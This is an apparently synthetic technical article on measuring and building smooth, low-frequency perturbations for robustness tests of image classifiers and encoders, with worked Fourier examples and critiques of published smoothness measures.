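# Smoothness of input perturbations in robustness tests of vision models

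## Size, spatial frequency and smoothness of an image change

A robustness test for a vision model makes a small change to an image and checks how much the model's behaviour changes. The model may be a classifier, which assigns the image to a category, or an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Testers usually define a small change by limiting how far pixel values may move. Within that limit, the change can still vary slowly across the image, like soft shading, or quickly, like fine grain. This property is called smoothness, and the standard way to measure it is spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across the image.

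A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, is an array of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 8/255 to every number brightens the whole image by about 3% of the scale. This is the smoothest change possible, because it does not vary across the image. The roughest change of the same size adds and subtracts 8/255 in a checkerboard, so that each pixel moves the opposite way from its four nearest neighbours.

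### Size

Write x for the image and δ for the change, or perturbation, so that the model sees x + δ. The usual measures of the size of δ are the ℓp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, this is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, the largest changes dominate, and the limiting case, ℓ∞, is the largest single change. Both perturbations above have an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 8/255, about 12.2.

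The shading and the grain also have the same ℓp norm for every other p. An ℓp norm depends only on the absolute values of the entries, not on their order, so flipping signs or shuffling entries around the image leaves it unchanged.

A budget is the largest perturbation a test allows, usually written as a limit ε on one of these norms. The norms allow quite different perturbations. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 12.2 allows both perturbations above, but also allows turning about 49 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged. The choice of p can therefore influence which kind of perturbation an attack produces. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that most work defaults to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without examining that choice.

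Perturbations of equal size can differ in visibility, and smooth ones are not necessarily harder to notice. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, taken from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. They judged that at this size, perturbations free to take any pattern were imperceptible, while slowly varying ones were easy to see.

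### Adversarial perturbations, noise and corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is the result of a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, L a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and S the set of allowed perturbations, typically every δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. The standard method is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient (which way to change each number to raise the loss), takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into S if it has left, and repeats.

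The one-step version for ℓ∞ moves every number up or down by ε, according to the sign of the gradient. With ε = 8/255, the perturbation has the same ℓp norms as the uniform shift and the checkerboard, unless some gradients are zero or some pixels are already at the end of the scale. The three perturbations differ only in their pattern of signs, and there are 2^150,528 possible patterns.

Gradient search could miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The angles between the perturbations were near 90°, so the restarts had not all found the same one. This is decent evidence that further gradient search would not find much higher losses, though an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist. Mądry and colleagues also used the ℓ∞ ball to approximate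 perceptual similarity and left richer notions of similarity to future work. Restricting the set of allowed perturbations, S, to smooth ones is one way to pursue this.

Random noise involves no search. Choosing each sign by coin toss also gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 8/255, but the test measures how the model handles a typical pattern instead of the most harmful one.

Common corruptions are changes that cameras, weather and file formats produce, such as blur, fog or compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a benchmark from 15 of them at five severities each. They defined corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions as they might occur in the world, in contrast to its worst-case accuracy over small perturbations tailored to it. Their corruptions have severity levels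 but no norm limit.

Success on adversarial tests is poor evidence of success on corruption tests, and vice versa. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) argues that extra robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply extra robustness to corruptions. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attacks had already broken, made predictions much steadier under mild everyday image changes.

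Blurring makes an image smoother, but the perturbation it adds, the blurred image minus the original, consists mostly of the fine detail that was removed. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequency content of such differences for a range of corruptions in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The perturbations from many of the blurs were relatively high in frequency, while those from fog and contrast changes were low.

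### Spatial frequency

The Fourier transform rewrites an image, or a perturbation, as a sum of waves. Each wave is a set of parallel light and dark stripes with one spacing and one direction, and the transform gives its strength and the position of its stripes. For one colour channel of M by N pixels, the discrete version is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M + vn/N)}$$

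where u and v count complete cycles along the two sides of the image. The complex exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine. Pixel values are real numbers, so the waves come in matching pairs, as the image-processing text *Fourier transform* points out. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the whole operation as an orthonormal change of basis, meaning a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. It loses nothing, and the inverse transform recovers every pixel.

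A pixel grid can represent at most 0.5 cycles per pixel along either side, because the fastest wave reverses from each pixel to the next and so takes two pixels to complete a cycle. Any faster wave gives the same pixel values as some slower one. In a 224×224 image, the maximum is 112 cycles along each side. The checkerboard is the single wave at this maximum in both directions, (112, 112), and the uniform shift has frequency (0, 0).

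Frequency in cycles per pixel is frequency in cycles per image divided by the image's width in pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, sixteen cycles per image is 0.071 cycles per pixel, and the stripes repeat every 14 pixels. Enlarging the image to 448 pixels leaves it at sixteen cycles per image but lowers the frequency to 0.036 cycles per pixel. Sixteen cycles per image is the highest possible frequency in the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, so a rule such as "nothing above 16 cycles per image" excludes nothing there but excludes most patterns at 224 pixels. A frequency limit should therefore be reported with its unit and the image size.

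The power of a wave is its squared strength, and the power spectrum shows how an image or perturbation divides its power among frequencies. People often group frequencies into octaves, bands whose upper end is twice the lower. For an image 224 pixels wide, the highest frequency is 112 cycles per image, so the top octave runs from 56 to 112 cycles, the next from 28 to 56, then 14 to 28, and 7 to 14. If a wave's frequency is taken as the larger of u and v (ignoring sign), about three quarters of all the waves on a 224-pixel grid are in the top octave, and under half a percent are at 7 cycles or below. Random noise spreads its power evenly over the waves on average, so an unplanned perturbation is nearly all fine grain. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies.

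A low-pass filter keeps low-frequency waves and weakens high-frequency ones. Fleet and Jepson work through a small example, which replaces each value in a row by a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½, ¼. This multiplies a wave of frequency ω (in radians per pixel, 2π times the cycles per pixel) by ½(1 + cos ω). The factor is 1 for the uniform shift (ω = 0), ½ at 56 cycles per image (ω = π/2), and 0 for pixel-by-pixel alternation (ω = π). Of the two opening perturbations, the filter therefore leaves the uniform shift unchanged and removes the checkerboard, even though the two have the same size in every ℓp norm. Scores for roughness build on this difference.

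Many attacks use the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that also underlies JPEG compression. It uses only cosines, and its index counts half-cycles across the image, so index 128 means 64 cycles. The Fourier transform treats the image as if it repeated endlessly, so a gentle ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right has an abrupt jump where the copies meet, which adds high frequencies. The cosine transform avoids this jump by treating the image as if it were mirrored at its edges. Sharma and colleagues made low-frequency perturbations by setting all but the lowest n × n cosine components to zero. On 299-pixel images, n = 128 keeps about 18% of the components.

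Parseval's theorem connects frequency back to size:

$$\sum_{m,n} |\delta(m,n)|^2 = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2$$

The squared ℓ2 size of a perturbation equals the sum of its power over all waves, up to a constant. Fleet and Jepson explain this by noting that rotations do not change the lengths of vectors. For the uniform shift, the only nonzero entry is F(0, 0) = 50,176 × 8/255, about 1,574 in each channel. Squaring this, dividing by 50,176 and adding the three channels gives 148, whose square root is 12.2, as before. The checkerboard gives the same sum, but its nonzero entry is in the opposite corner of the spectrum. A tester can therefore split an ℓ2 budget among frequency bands so that the squared sizes of the parts add up to the square of the total budget.

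Removing high frequencies from a perturbation can increase its ℓ∞ size even when it reduces the ℓ2 size. For example, if a perturbation consists of broad stripes alternating between +8/255 and −8/255, removing everything except the lowest-frequency wave reduces the ℓ2 size by about 10%. But the remaining wave peaks at 4/π times the height of the stripes, about 10.2/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 that the original stripes met. Anyone who filters a perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit therefore has to check the limit again.

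### Tolerance by features and by answers

A model can withstand a perturbation in two senses. Its answer may stay the same, or its features may: the numbers φ(x) that it computes internally before answering. A raw distance between features means little, since one model's features may be ten times larger than another's. The natural yardstick is how far features move between different images:

$$\frac{\big\langle \|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|^2 \big\rangle}{\big\langle \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(z)\|^2 \big\rangle}$$

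where x and z are different images and the angle brackets denote averages. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, used ratios of this form for a network's output. Features tolerate a perturbation when the ratio is small. Since it compares squares, a value of 0.01 means that features moved about a tenth of the usual distance between images.

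Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors, is a common alternative, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports it for images before and after a change. Cosine similarity also needs to be compared with its typical value for unrelated images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one set of features from a small model, pasting misleading text onto the image left a cosine similarity of 0.82, while unrelated images averaged about 0.77. The text overlay moved those features 78% of the distance between unrelated images, and a small translation moved them 4%.

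The overlay nonetheless changed the chosen answer in only 19% of trials. The 78% probably overstates the effect on vision, since those features came from freely generated text, whose wording can vary. At the last position before the answer began, the gap was smaller but still clear, with similarities of 0.87 for the overlay and 0.99 for translation.

An unchanged answer therefore does not show that the features stayed the same. It is safer to infer an unchanged answer from a small change in features. CLIP is an encoder that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short text descriptions. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) proved an inequality that, applied to a clean image x and a perturbed image x+δ, limits the change in any of these similarity scores to at most 2‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖/‖φ(x)‖. The answer cannot change if the best description led the runner-up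 by more than twice that limit. If the lead was smaller, a small change in features may be enough to change the answer, depending on its direction.

In practice, the effect of a feature shift depends on its direction as well as its length. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) matched feature shifts of almost equal length in an image classifier (the median difference in length was 1% to 3%, depending on the layer) and found that their effects on the predicted probabilities typically differed by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) likewise found that similar feature shifts in corrupted road scenes accompanied very different shifts in the hazard decision.

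An attack on answers maximises the classification loss, while an attack on features maximises how far the features move and needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP to resist feature attacks at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and compared it with an earlier method that trained against classification attacks. They then used the encoders trained at 2/255 in LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. The encoder trained against feature attacks averaged 71.1 on clean images and 33.2 under attack at 2/255, compared with 61.6 and 28.3 for the earlier method. For an encoder that serves many tasks, it seems better to train for stable features than for stable classifications.

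### What "smooth" describes

In this literature, "smooth" can describe several things. One is the added perturbation δ, as it has so far. Another is a displacement of the image, which moves pixel values to new places without changing them. Petrini and colleagues write the displaced image as x(s − τ(s)), where the displacement field τ gives the distance and direction to move each point s. A smooth τ moves neighbouring points by almost the same distance and in almost the same direction.

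A smooth displacement need not produce a smooth δ. If a picture of a black bar on white is shifted sideways by one pixel, the displacement is uniform, but δ is a pair of one-pixel lines at the edges of the bar, with ℓ∞ size 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would exclude this shift, though hardly any viewer would call it a large change.

Finally, "smooth" can describe how gradually a model's output varies with its input. Petrini and colleagues use the word this way when they remark that a network fitted to more data becomes a rougher function. A model's response can be rough even when the perturbation is smooth, and vice versa. Here, "smooth" describes the perturbation and the displacement, whose smoothness a tester can fix before choosing a model.

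## Scoring how smooth a perturbation is

A low-pass filter leaves the uniform shift alone and removes the checkerboard, so the amount that a filter removes can serve as a measure of roughness. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, defined roughness this way for an attack that searches for smooth perturbations:

$$\Omega(\delta; h) = \|\delta - \delta * h\|_2^2$$

Here h is the filter's kernel, the set of weights it uses to average neighbouring pixels, and δ * h is the filtered perturbation. The tester chooses h, which determines what counts as rough.

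### What a blur removes

If H(u, v) is the factor by which the filter multiplies each wave, then subtracting the filtered perturbation from the original multiplies that wave by 1 − H. By Parseval's theorem, and ignoring the edges of the image,

$$\Omega(\delta; h) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2\,\big(1-H(u,v)\big)^2$$

Doubling a perturbation quadruples Ω, although the pattern stays the same, so Dabouei and colleagues also report Ω/‖δ‖². This normalised roughness is the average of (1 − H)² over the waves in δ, weighted by their power, and lies between 0 and 1 for a Gaussian blur.

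A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels has H = exp(−2π²σ²f²), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 1 and an image 224 pixels wide, vertical stripes at 56 cycles per image have f = 0.25, so H is 0.29 and the normalised roughness is (1 − 0.29)², about 0.50. Stripes at 4 cycles score about 0.00004, and stripes at 112 cycles score 0.99. For comparison, random noise scores 0.76 on average.

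Without the division, a difference in size can reverse the ranking. If the 112-cycle stripes have half the ℓ2 size of the 56-cycle stripes, they have half the Ω, so the finer pattern ranks as smoother.

The score also depends on σ. It reaches one half at roughly 1/(4σ) cycles per pixel, so a wider blur gives lower-frequency waves higher scores. With σ = 10, the 4-cycle stripes score 0.22 instead of 0.00004. A roughness score is therefore hard to interpret without its σ and the image size.

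Two implementation details affect the score, especially for very smooth perturbations. Dabouei and colleagues cut the kernel off at a width of 5σ, or five pixels when σ = 1, which lowers the score of the 112-cycle stripes from 0.99 to 0.95. The treatment of edges can have a larger effect. A blur that treats everything outside the image as zero changes the border of a uniform shift, which then scores about 0.0017 instead of 0, roughly forty times the score of the 4-cycle stripes.

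Dabouei and colleagues used σ = 1 to score attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. Perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, averaged between 0.66 and 0.87. They were rougher than random noise on four of the five classifiers. SmoothFool's perturbations averaged between 0.035 and 0.051.

The undivided scores, Ω, in the same table are harder to trust. For one comparison attack on the classifier VGG16, the average ℓ2 size is 4.90 and the average normalised roughness is 0.358. These averages suggest an Ω of about 0.358 × 4.90², or 8.6, but the table gives 0.089. The average of a product can differ from the product of the averages, but a gap of nearly a hundredfold probably means the columns use different scales.

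A filter can also have a sharp cutoff, with H equal to either 1 or 0. In *SRAP*, Cho, Ko and Kang (2026) divide a perturbation into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the cosine transform to each. They count a component as high-frequency if the standard JPEG table for brightness gives it a rounding step of 40 or more, and their score is the share of the perturbation's squared size in those components. Random noise scores 0.64, since 41 of the 64 components qualify. The perturbations they made by projected gradient descent for ten face photographs scored 0.42, so these were smoother than noise by this measure, even though Cho and colleagues stress how much high-frequency content they contain.

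The squared sizes of a perturbation's smooth and rough parts add up to its total squared size when a sharp frequency cutoff separates them, but not when a Gaussian blur does. For the 56-cycle stripes at σ = 1, the smooth part has 8% of the squared size and the rough part 50%. The remaining 41% comes from the overlap between the two parts, because the blur weakens this wave without removing it. With a blur, the "low-frequency share" is therefore not 100% minus the "high-frequency share".

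*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports such shares at σ = 1.5 for perturbations that people add to their photographs to defeat face recognition. For MI-FGSM, a standard gradient attack with momentum, it gives a high-frequency share of 72% and, in a separate run, a low-frequency share of 36%. These sum to 108%, but overlap between the two bands should bring the total below 100%, so either the runs or the definitions differ.

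### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Other measures need no filter and compare neighbouring pixels directly. The Dirichlet energy is the sum of squared differences between neighbours:

$$E(\delta) = \sum_{m,n} \big[\delta(m{+}1,n)-\delta(m,n)\big]^2 + \big[\delta(m,n{+}1)-\delta(m,n)\big]^2$$

For a continuous image, the corresponding quantity is the integral of the squared gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which brightness changes with position. In 2020, *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* used the square root of this integral as a seminorm. Unlike a norm, a seminorm can be zero for a nonzero function, as it is here for the uniform shift.

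A Sobolev norm combines size and gradient. Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, used Sobolev norms to compare images while training image generators. The simplest one is the square root of the squared size plus the Dirichlet energy. The general form, for the version based on squares, is

$$\|\delta\|_{W^{s,2}}^2 \propto \sum_{u,v} \big(1+|\xi|^2\big)^{s}\,|F(u,v)|^2$$

where |ξ| is the frequency of the wave (u, v) in some chosen unit. Setting s = 0 gives back the ℓ2 norm. A positive s puts more weight on fine detail, and a negative s puts more on slow variation, so the norm measures roughness only when s is positive.

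The 1 in the bracket makes the result depend on the unit of ξ. Adler and Lunz chose units in which |ξ| is at most 5, so for s = 1 the finest wave has at most 26 times the weight of a uniform shift. If ξ were measured in cycles per image, 112-cycle stripes would have 12,545 times the weight.

Each of these measures, when squared, is a weighted sum of the waves' power, with weights specific to that measure. This follows from Parseval's theorem, because filters and differences that work the same way everywhere in the image act on each wave separately. The weights for vertical stripes on a 224-pixel image are as follows.

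| Measure | Weight on a wave's power | 4 cycles | 56 cycles | 112 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ω, Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | (1 − H)² | 0.00004 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Dirichlet energy | 4 sin²(πu/M) + 4 sin²(πv/N) | 0.013 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared size plus Dirichlet energy | 1 + the Dirichlet weight | 1.013 | 3 | 5 |

At low frequencies, doubling the frequency multiplies the Dirichlet weight by about 4 and the Ω weight by about 16. Ω therefore acts more like a cutoff than the Dirichlet energy, whose weight rises more gradually with frequency. For slow waves, the last measure depends mostly on size, so it is better suited to a budget than to a smoothness score.

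Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, tries to detect attacks without the original image by dividing the whole image's gradient energy by its squared size. The simplest version of this ratio was 0.0229 for a photograph of peppers. A one-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 raised it to 0.0937, and a 20-step attack raised it to 0.0445. A slow wave with the same peak height left it almost unchanged, at 0.0228.

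The ratio clearly responds to frequency as well as amplitude, but a test on one photograph is not enough to show that it can detect attacks. The ratio also includes the image's own detail, so a clean photograph of gravel could score higher than an attacked photograph of the sky. Corbino concedes that an attacker could search for a perturbation that keeps the ratio low.

"Dirichlet energy" can also refer to a property of the model rather than the perturbation. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022), it measures how steeply a model's output changes with its input.

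Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their squares. For colour images, *Center Smoothing* (2021) first combines the differences in the three channels with an ℓp norm, using ℓ1 in its experiments. According to Dabouei and colleagues, an earlier attack penalised total variation to make its perturbations easier to reproduce physically. Printers and cameras handle sharp differences between adjacent pixels poorly.

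Dirichlet energy sums the squared differences between neighboring pixels, so it gives a sharp jump a much higher score than a gradual rise of the same size. Total variation sums the absolute differences and scores both the same. For example, along one row of 224 pixels, a single step from 0 to 1 and an even ramp from 0 to 1 both have a total variation of 1, but their Dirichlet energies are 1 and 1/223, respectively.

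Total variation is also not a weighted sum over frequencies. Suppose one perturbation turns a single pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image from black to white, and another raises or lowers each pixel by 1/224, independently and with equal probability. Both have an ℓ2 size of 1. The single-pixel change has a flat power spectrum, and the noise has one on average, so every measure in the table gives them the same expected score. But the single-pixel change has a total variation of 4 and the noise about 448, so the single-pixel change counts as much smoother, although few people would call an isolated white dot smooth.

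### The measures of 2026

Duhme and colleagues wanted a score that does not depend on one choice of blur. They average over all smoothing strengths α:

$$T_C(\delta) = -\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,\big|C_\alpha(\delta)-\delta\big|\,d\alpha$$

C_α is a smoothing operator of strength α, and the minus sign makes smoother perturbations score higher. The definition assumes that as α grows, C_α(δ) approaches a uniform image equal to the mean of δ and its distance from δ increases. The exponential factor prevents the strongest smoothing, which changes almost any perturbation, from dominating the average.

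In the Gaussian version, α is the standard deviation of the blur, and Duhme and colleagues sample it at every whole number of pixels from 1 to 10. The exponential factor puts 63% of the weight on α = 1 and 95% on α of 3 or less, so the average over all strengths is mostly an average over narrow blurs. The stripes at 4, 56 and 112 cycles deviate by 0.02, 0.81 and 1.00 times their own size.

The low-pass version removes all frequencies above a cutoff, which falls as α rises. Duhme and colleagues set the cutoffs to (11 − α)², scaled to half the image size. If the largest value, 100, corresponds to 112 cycles on a 224-pixel image, the filter with 63% of the weight removes at most some diagonal waves, and the next cutoff is about 91 cycles. This version therefore gives little weight to differences among slow waves.

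SmoothFool defined a smoothness measure for adversarial attacks in 2019 and tabulated its values. Duhme and colleagues do not cite it, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such measures. If the bars in the formula denote ℓ2 size, the Gaussian version of their measure is close, at small σ, to the square root of the 2019 measure without the division by size. Their averaging over strengths and their third measure are new.

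The third measure uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which predicts a pixel by extending the slope at a neighbouring pixel in a straight line. Averaging the predictions from all neighbours gives an approximate image, and the score is minus the ℓ2 distance between this image and δ. A gentle ramp is easier to predict this way than a checkerboard.

The definition leaves open how to calculate the slope, and the choice matters. A common method takes half the difference between the pixels on either side. With four neighbours, the prediction error for vertical stripes is then

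$$\tfrac12\,|\cos\omega|\,(1-\cos\omega)$$

times their size, where ω is the frequency in radians per pixel. The error is 0.003 at 4 cycles, about 0.12 at 37 cycles and 1 at 112 cycles, but exactly 0 at 56 cycles. Stripes that repeat every four pixels would count as perfectly smooth. Taking the slope from the difference between a pixel and the next one avoids this, because the error then rises steadily with frequency.

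### Does the choice of p make attacks smoother?

Duhme and colleagues used the three measures to test how the choice of ℓp norm affects an attack. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four image datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, so the attacks were about equally effective. They also used two standard indices to score sparsity, the degree to which the change is concentrated in a few pixels.

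Averaged over models and datasets, smoothness rose with p until about p = 1.4, then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p at which the lowest of the five was highest. This was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which varied more. They conclude that values from 1.3 to 1.5 give the best trade-off and that the usual choices, 1 and 2, are generally suboptimal.

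In an earlier study, *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) also chose an intermediate value. They changed images to show what would make a classifier choose another category. With p = 1, single pixels took on unnatural colours, and with p = 2 the background changed too, so they used p = 1.5. Eighteen machine-learning researchers compared the results for 94 images and judged 49% of the p = 1.5 changes subtle yet understandable, against 42% for p = 2 and 35% for p = 1. This supports p = 1.5 for that purpose, but Boreiko and colleagues did not measure smoothness.

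It is not obvious why p should affect smoothness at all. If w is the gradient of the loss, the best single step under an ℓp limit, ignoring the limits of the pixel scale, is

$$\delta_i \propto \operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

For p = 2, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. For p = 1.5 the gradient entries are squared, and for p = 1.2 they are raised to the fifth power, so the largest ones dominate. Lowering p therefore concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The formula does not take neighbouring pixels into account, so any effect on smoothness has to come from the pattern of the gradient.

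The reported rise in smoothness may reflect only the size of the perturbation δ, because none of the three scores divides by that size and equally effective attacks differ in it. Suppose a model's loss is linear in the pixels and its gradient entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The perturbation then has the flat spectrum of random noise at every p, with a normalised roughness of 0.76. But compared with p = 2, the ℓ2 size needed for the same effect on the loss is 2.05 times as large at p = 1.2, 1.38 times at p = 1.3, 1.18 times at p = 1.4, and 1.09 times at p = 1.5. As p increases, a smoothness score that isn't divided by size would therefore rise steeply and level off at around p = 1.4, much as in the experiment, even though smoothness doesn't change.

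Real gradients are not independent draws, and p may also have some effect on smoothness itself. The published scores mix that effect with the effect of perturbation size, and dividing each score by ‖δ‖₂ would separate the two.

Another problem is that Duhme and colleagues rescaled the curves separately for each measure, model and dataset, so a trivial change in smoothness looks as large as a drastic one. The rescaling also makes an intermediate optimum likely. If one curve rises from 0 to 1 and another falls from 1 to 0, the lower of the two is 0 at both ends, so it must peak somewhere between them.

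The results near p = 1 also come from two different algorithms. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD, a form of projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, at p = 1. They used Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upwards, which Boreiko and colleagues had developed because the usual projection step is not available for most values of p. Both smoothness and sparsity change abruptly between 1 and 1.01, and Duhme and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm contributes to this.

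The paper first describes the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as less sparse than those from Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01, but later describes them as more sparse, citing the same graph. In a separate count of changed pixels, the ℓ1-APGD perturbations were less sparse for most models.

Duhme and colleagues also attribute the peak in sparsity at p = 1.3, rather than at p = 1, mainly to the switch. But Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced every result from p = 1.01 upwards, so the switch cannot explain why sparsity declines as p falls from 1.3 to 1.01. Poor convergence at low p seems a more likely cause, since they report numerical instability below p = 1.01.

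The paper misprints the ℓp norm by putting the exponent 1/p inside the sum. As written, the formula gives the ℓ1 norm for every p. The results vary with p, so this is presumably a typing error and not a fault in the code.

### What a single score leaves out

A properly normalised score still reduces a spectrum to one number, so very different perturbations can have almost the same score. At σ = 1, an equal mixture of 4-cycle and 112-cycle stripes has a normalised roughness of 0.49, and 56-cycle stripes have 0.50. The mixture combines soft shading with the finest possible grain, while the 56-cycle stripes contain neither.

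A smoothness score also discards location, as the single white pixel and the random noise illustrate, and location can have a large effect on a real system. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared tests that shrink a whole photograph with software that first aligns and crops the face. Switching to the second method lowered the success rate of evenly spread perturbations by 21.7 percentage points. The drop was 6.9 points when the same optimiser concentrated the perturbation on the face at the same resolution. The concentrated perturbations had a higher peak, 32/255 instead of 16/255, which may account for part of the difference.

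The visibility of a perturbation also depends on where it falls in the image. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, weight the squared difference between neighbouring pixels of δ by how similar those pixels are in the original image. A jump in δ therefore adds much more to the score in a clear sky than along the edge of a building. The score is still a sum of squares, but it depends on the image and no longer reduces to one weight per frequency.

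Phase, the position of each wave's stripes, does not affect any score based on the power spectrum, but it can determine whether an attack works. Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the points at which face-recognition software samples a photograph by half an output pixel, a little over one pixel of the original. MI-FGSM perturbations built at full resolution lost 31.2 percentage points of success, while those built on a 64 × 64 grid and then enlarged lost only 0.4 points. The smoother perturbations depended less on exact alignment, but a roughness score would be the same before and after the shift.

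Smoothness scores can be unaffected by a pattern's orientation and colour. A score based on a round blur is the same for horizontal and vertical stripes of the same frequency. Adding a pattern to all three colour channels gets the same score as adding it to red and subtracting it from green, although the first changes brightness and the second mainly changes colour. Corbino's ratio uses a greyscale copy of the image, so a pattern that shifts colours without altering the grey values doesn't affect it. Dabouei and colleagues found that even a colour shift with no spatial pattern, made by adding a well-chosen constant to each channel, could fool a classifier.

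Reporting several measurements recovers much of the detail that a single smoothness score loses. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) gives the power spectrum of its perturbations in each colour channel, the share of power in broad frequency bands, and pictures of the perturbations. Its spectra average over all directions, so they don't distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. A two-dimensional spectrum for each channel would, and repeating the test with the perturbation shifted by a pixel would show whether the result depends on phase.

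## Building robustness tests from smooth perturbations

A roughness score can rank perturbations after an attack has made them. To test a model only on smooth perturbations, a tester has to build smoothness into the search. Existing methods differ in what they fix in advance, what they search over, and how strongly they guarantee that the final δ is smooth.

### A hard frequency limit

The most direct method restricts perturbations to low spatial frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) lets an attack change only the lowest fraction r of the cosine coefficients along each axis, separately for each colour channel. This multiplies the number of values to search by r². For a 224-pixel image and r = 1/8, 28 × 28 coefficients remain per channel, or 2,352 values in total instead of 150,528. The coefficients are numbered from 0 to 27 along each axis,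 and each step adds half a cycle, so the highest remaining frequency is 13.5 cycles per image along either side.

A random attack draws the low-frequency coefficients at random, sets the rest to zero and applies the inverse transform. A gradient attack takes the cosine transform of the pixel gradient and drops the high-frequency entries. The remaining entries are the exact gradient with respect to the low-frequency coefficients, because the transform, suitably scaled, rotates the coordinates.

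Restricting perturbations to smooth ones makes successful perturbations larger. Guo and colleagues tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. At r = 1/8, which keeps 1.6% of the coefficients, the mean squared change was 2.5 times the unrestricted value. For a linear classifier, this would mean that those coefficients held about 40% of the gradient's squared size. Real classifiers are not linear, so the 40% is only a rough guide.

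*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) expresses the same restriction as a matrix. Its rows are the allowed cosine waves, possibly mixed by a rotation, and the attack searches for how much of each row to use. The rotation changes the coordinates of the search but not the set of perturbations the attack can reach.

A low-frequency mask removes fine detail and shrinks the search space, and either change could affect the result. To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues compared masks that keep the lowest n × n cosine components with masks that keep the same number from the middle of the range or chosen at random. They say their high-frequency mask also keeps n × n components, but as they define it, the mask removes the lowest n × n and keeps the rest, which is 82% of the total at n = 128 on 299-pixel images.

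In that attack, the model's input is x plus the masked δ. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for later frequency-based attacks, in which the mask acts on x + δ. Masking the sum also changes x during the search, so the search optimises δ for a different image from the one in the final test. The paper cites *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) among the attacks that use the cosine transform.

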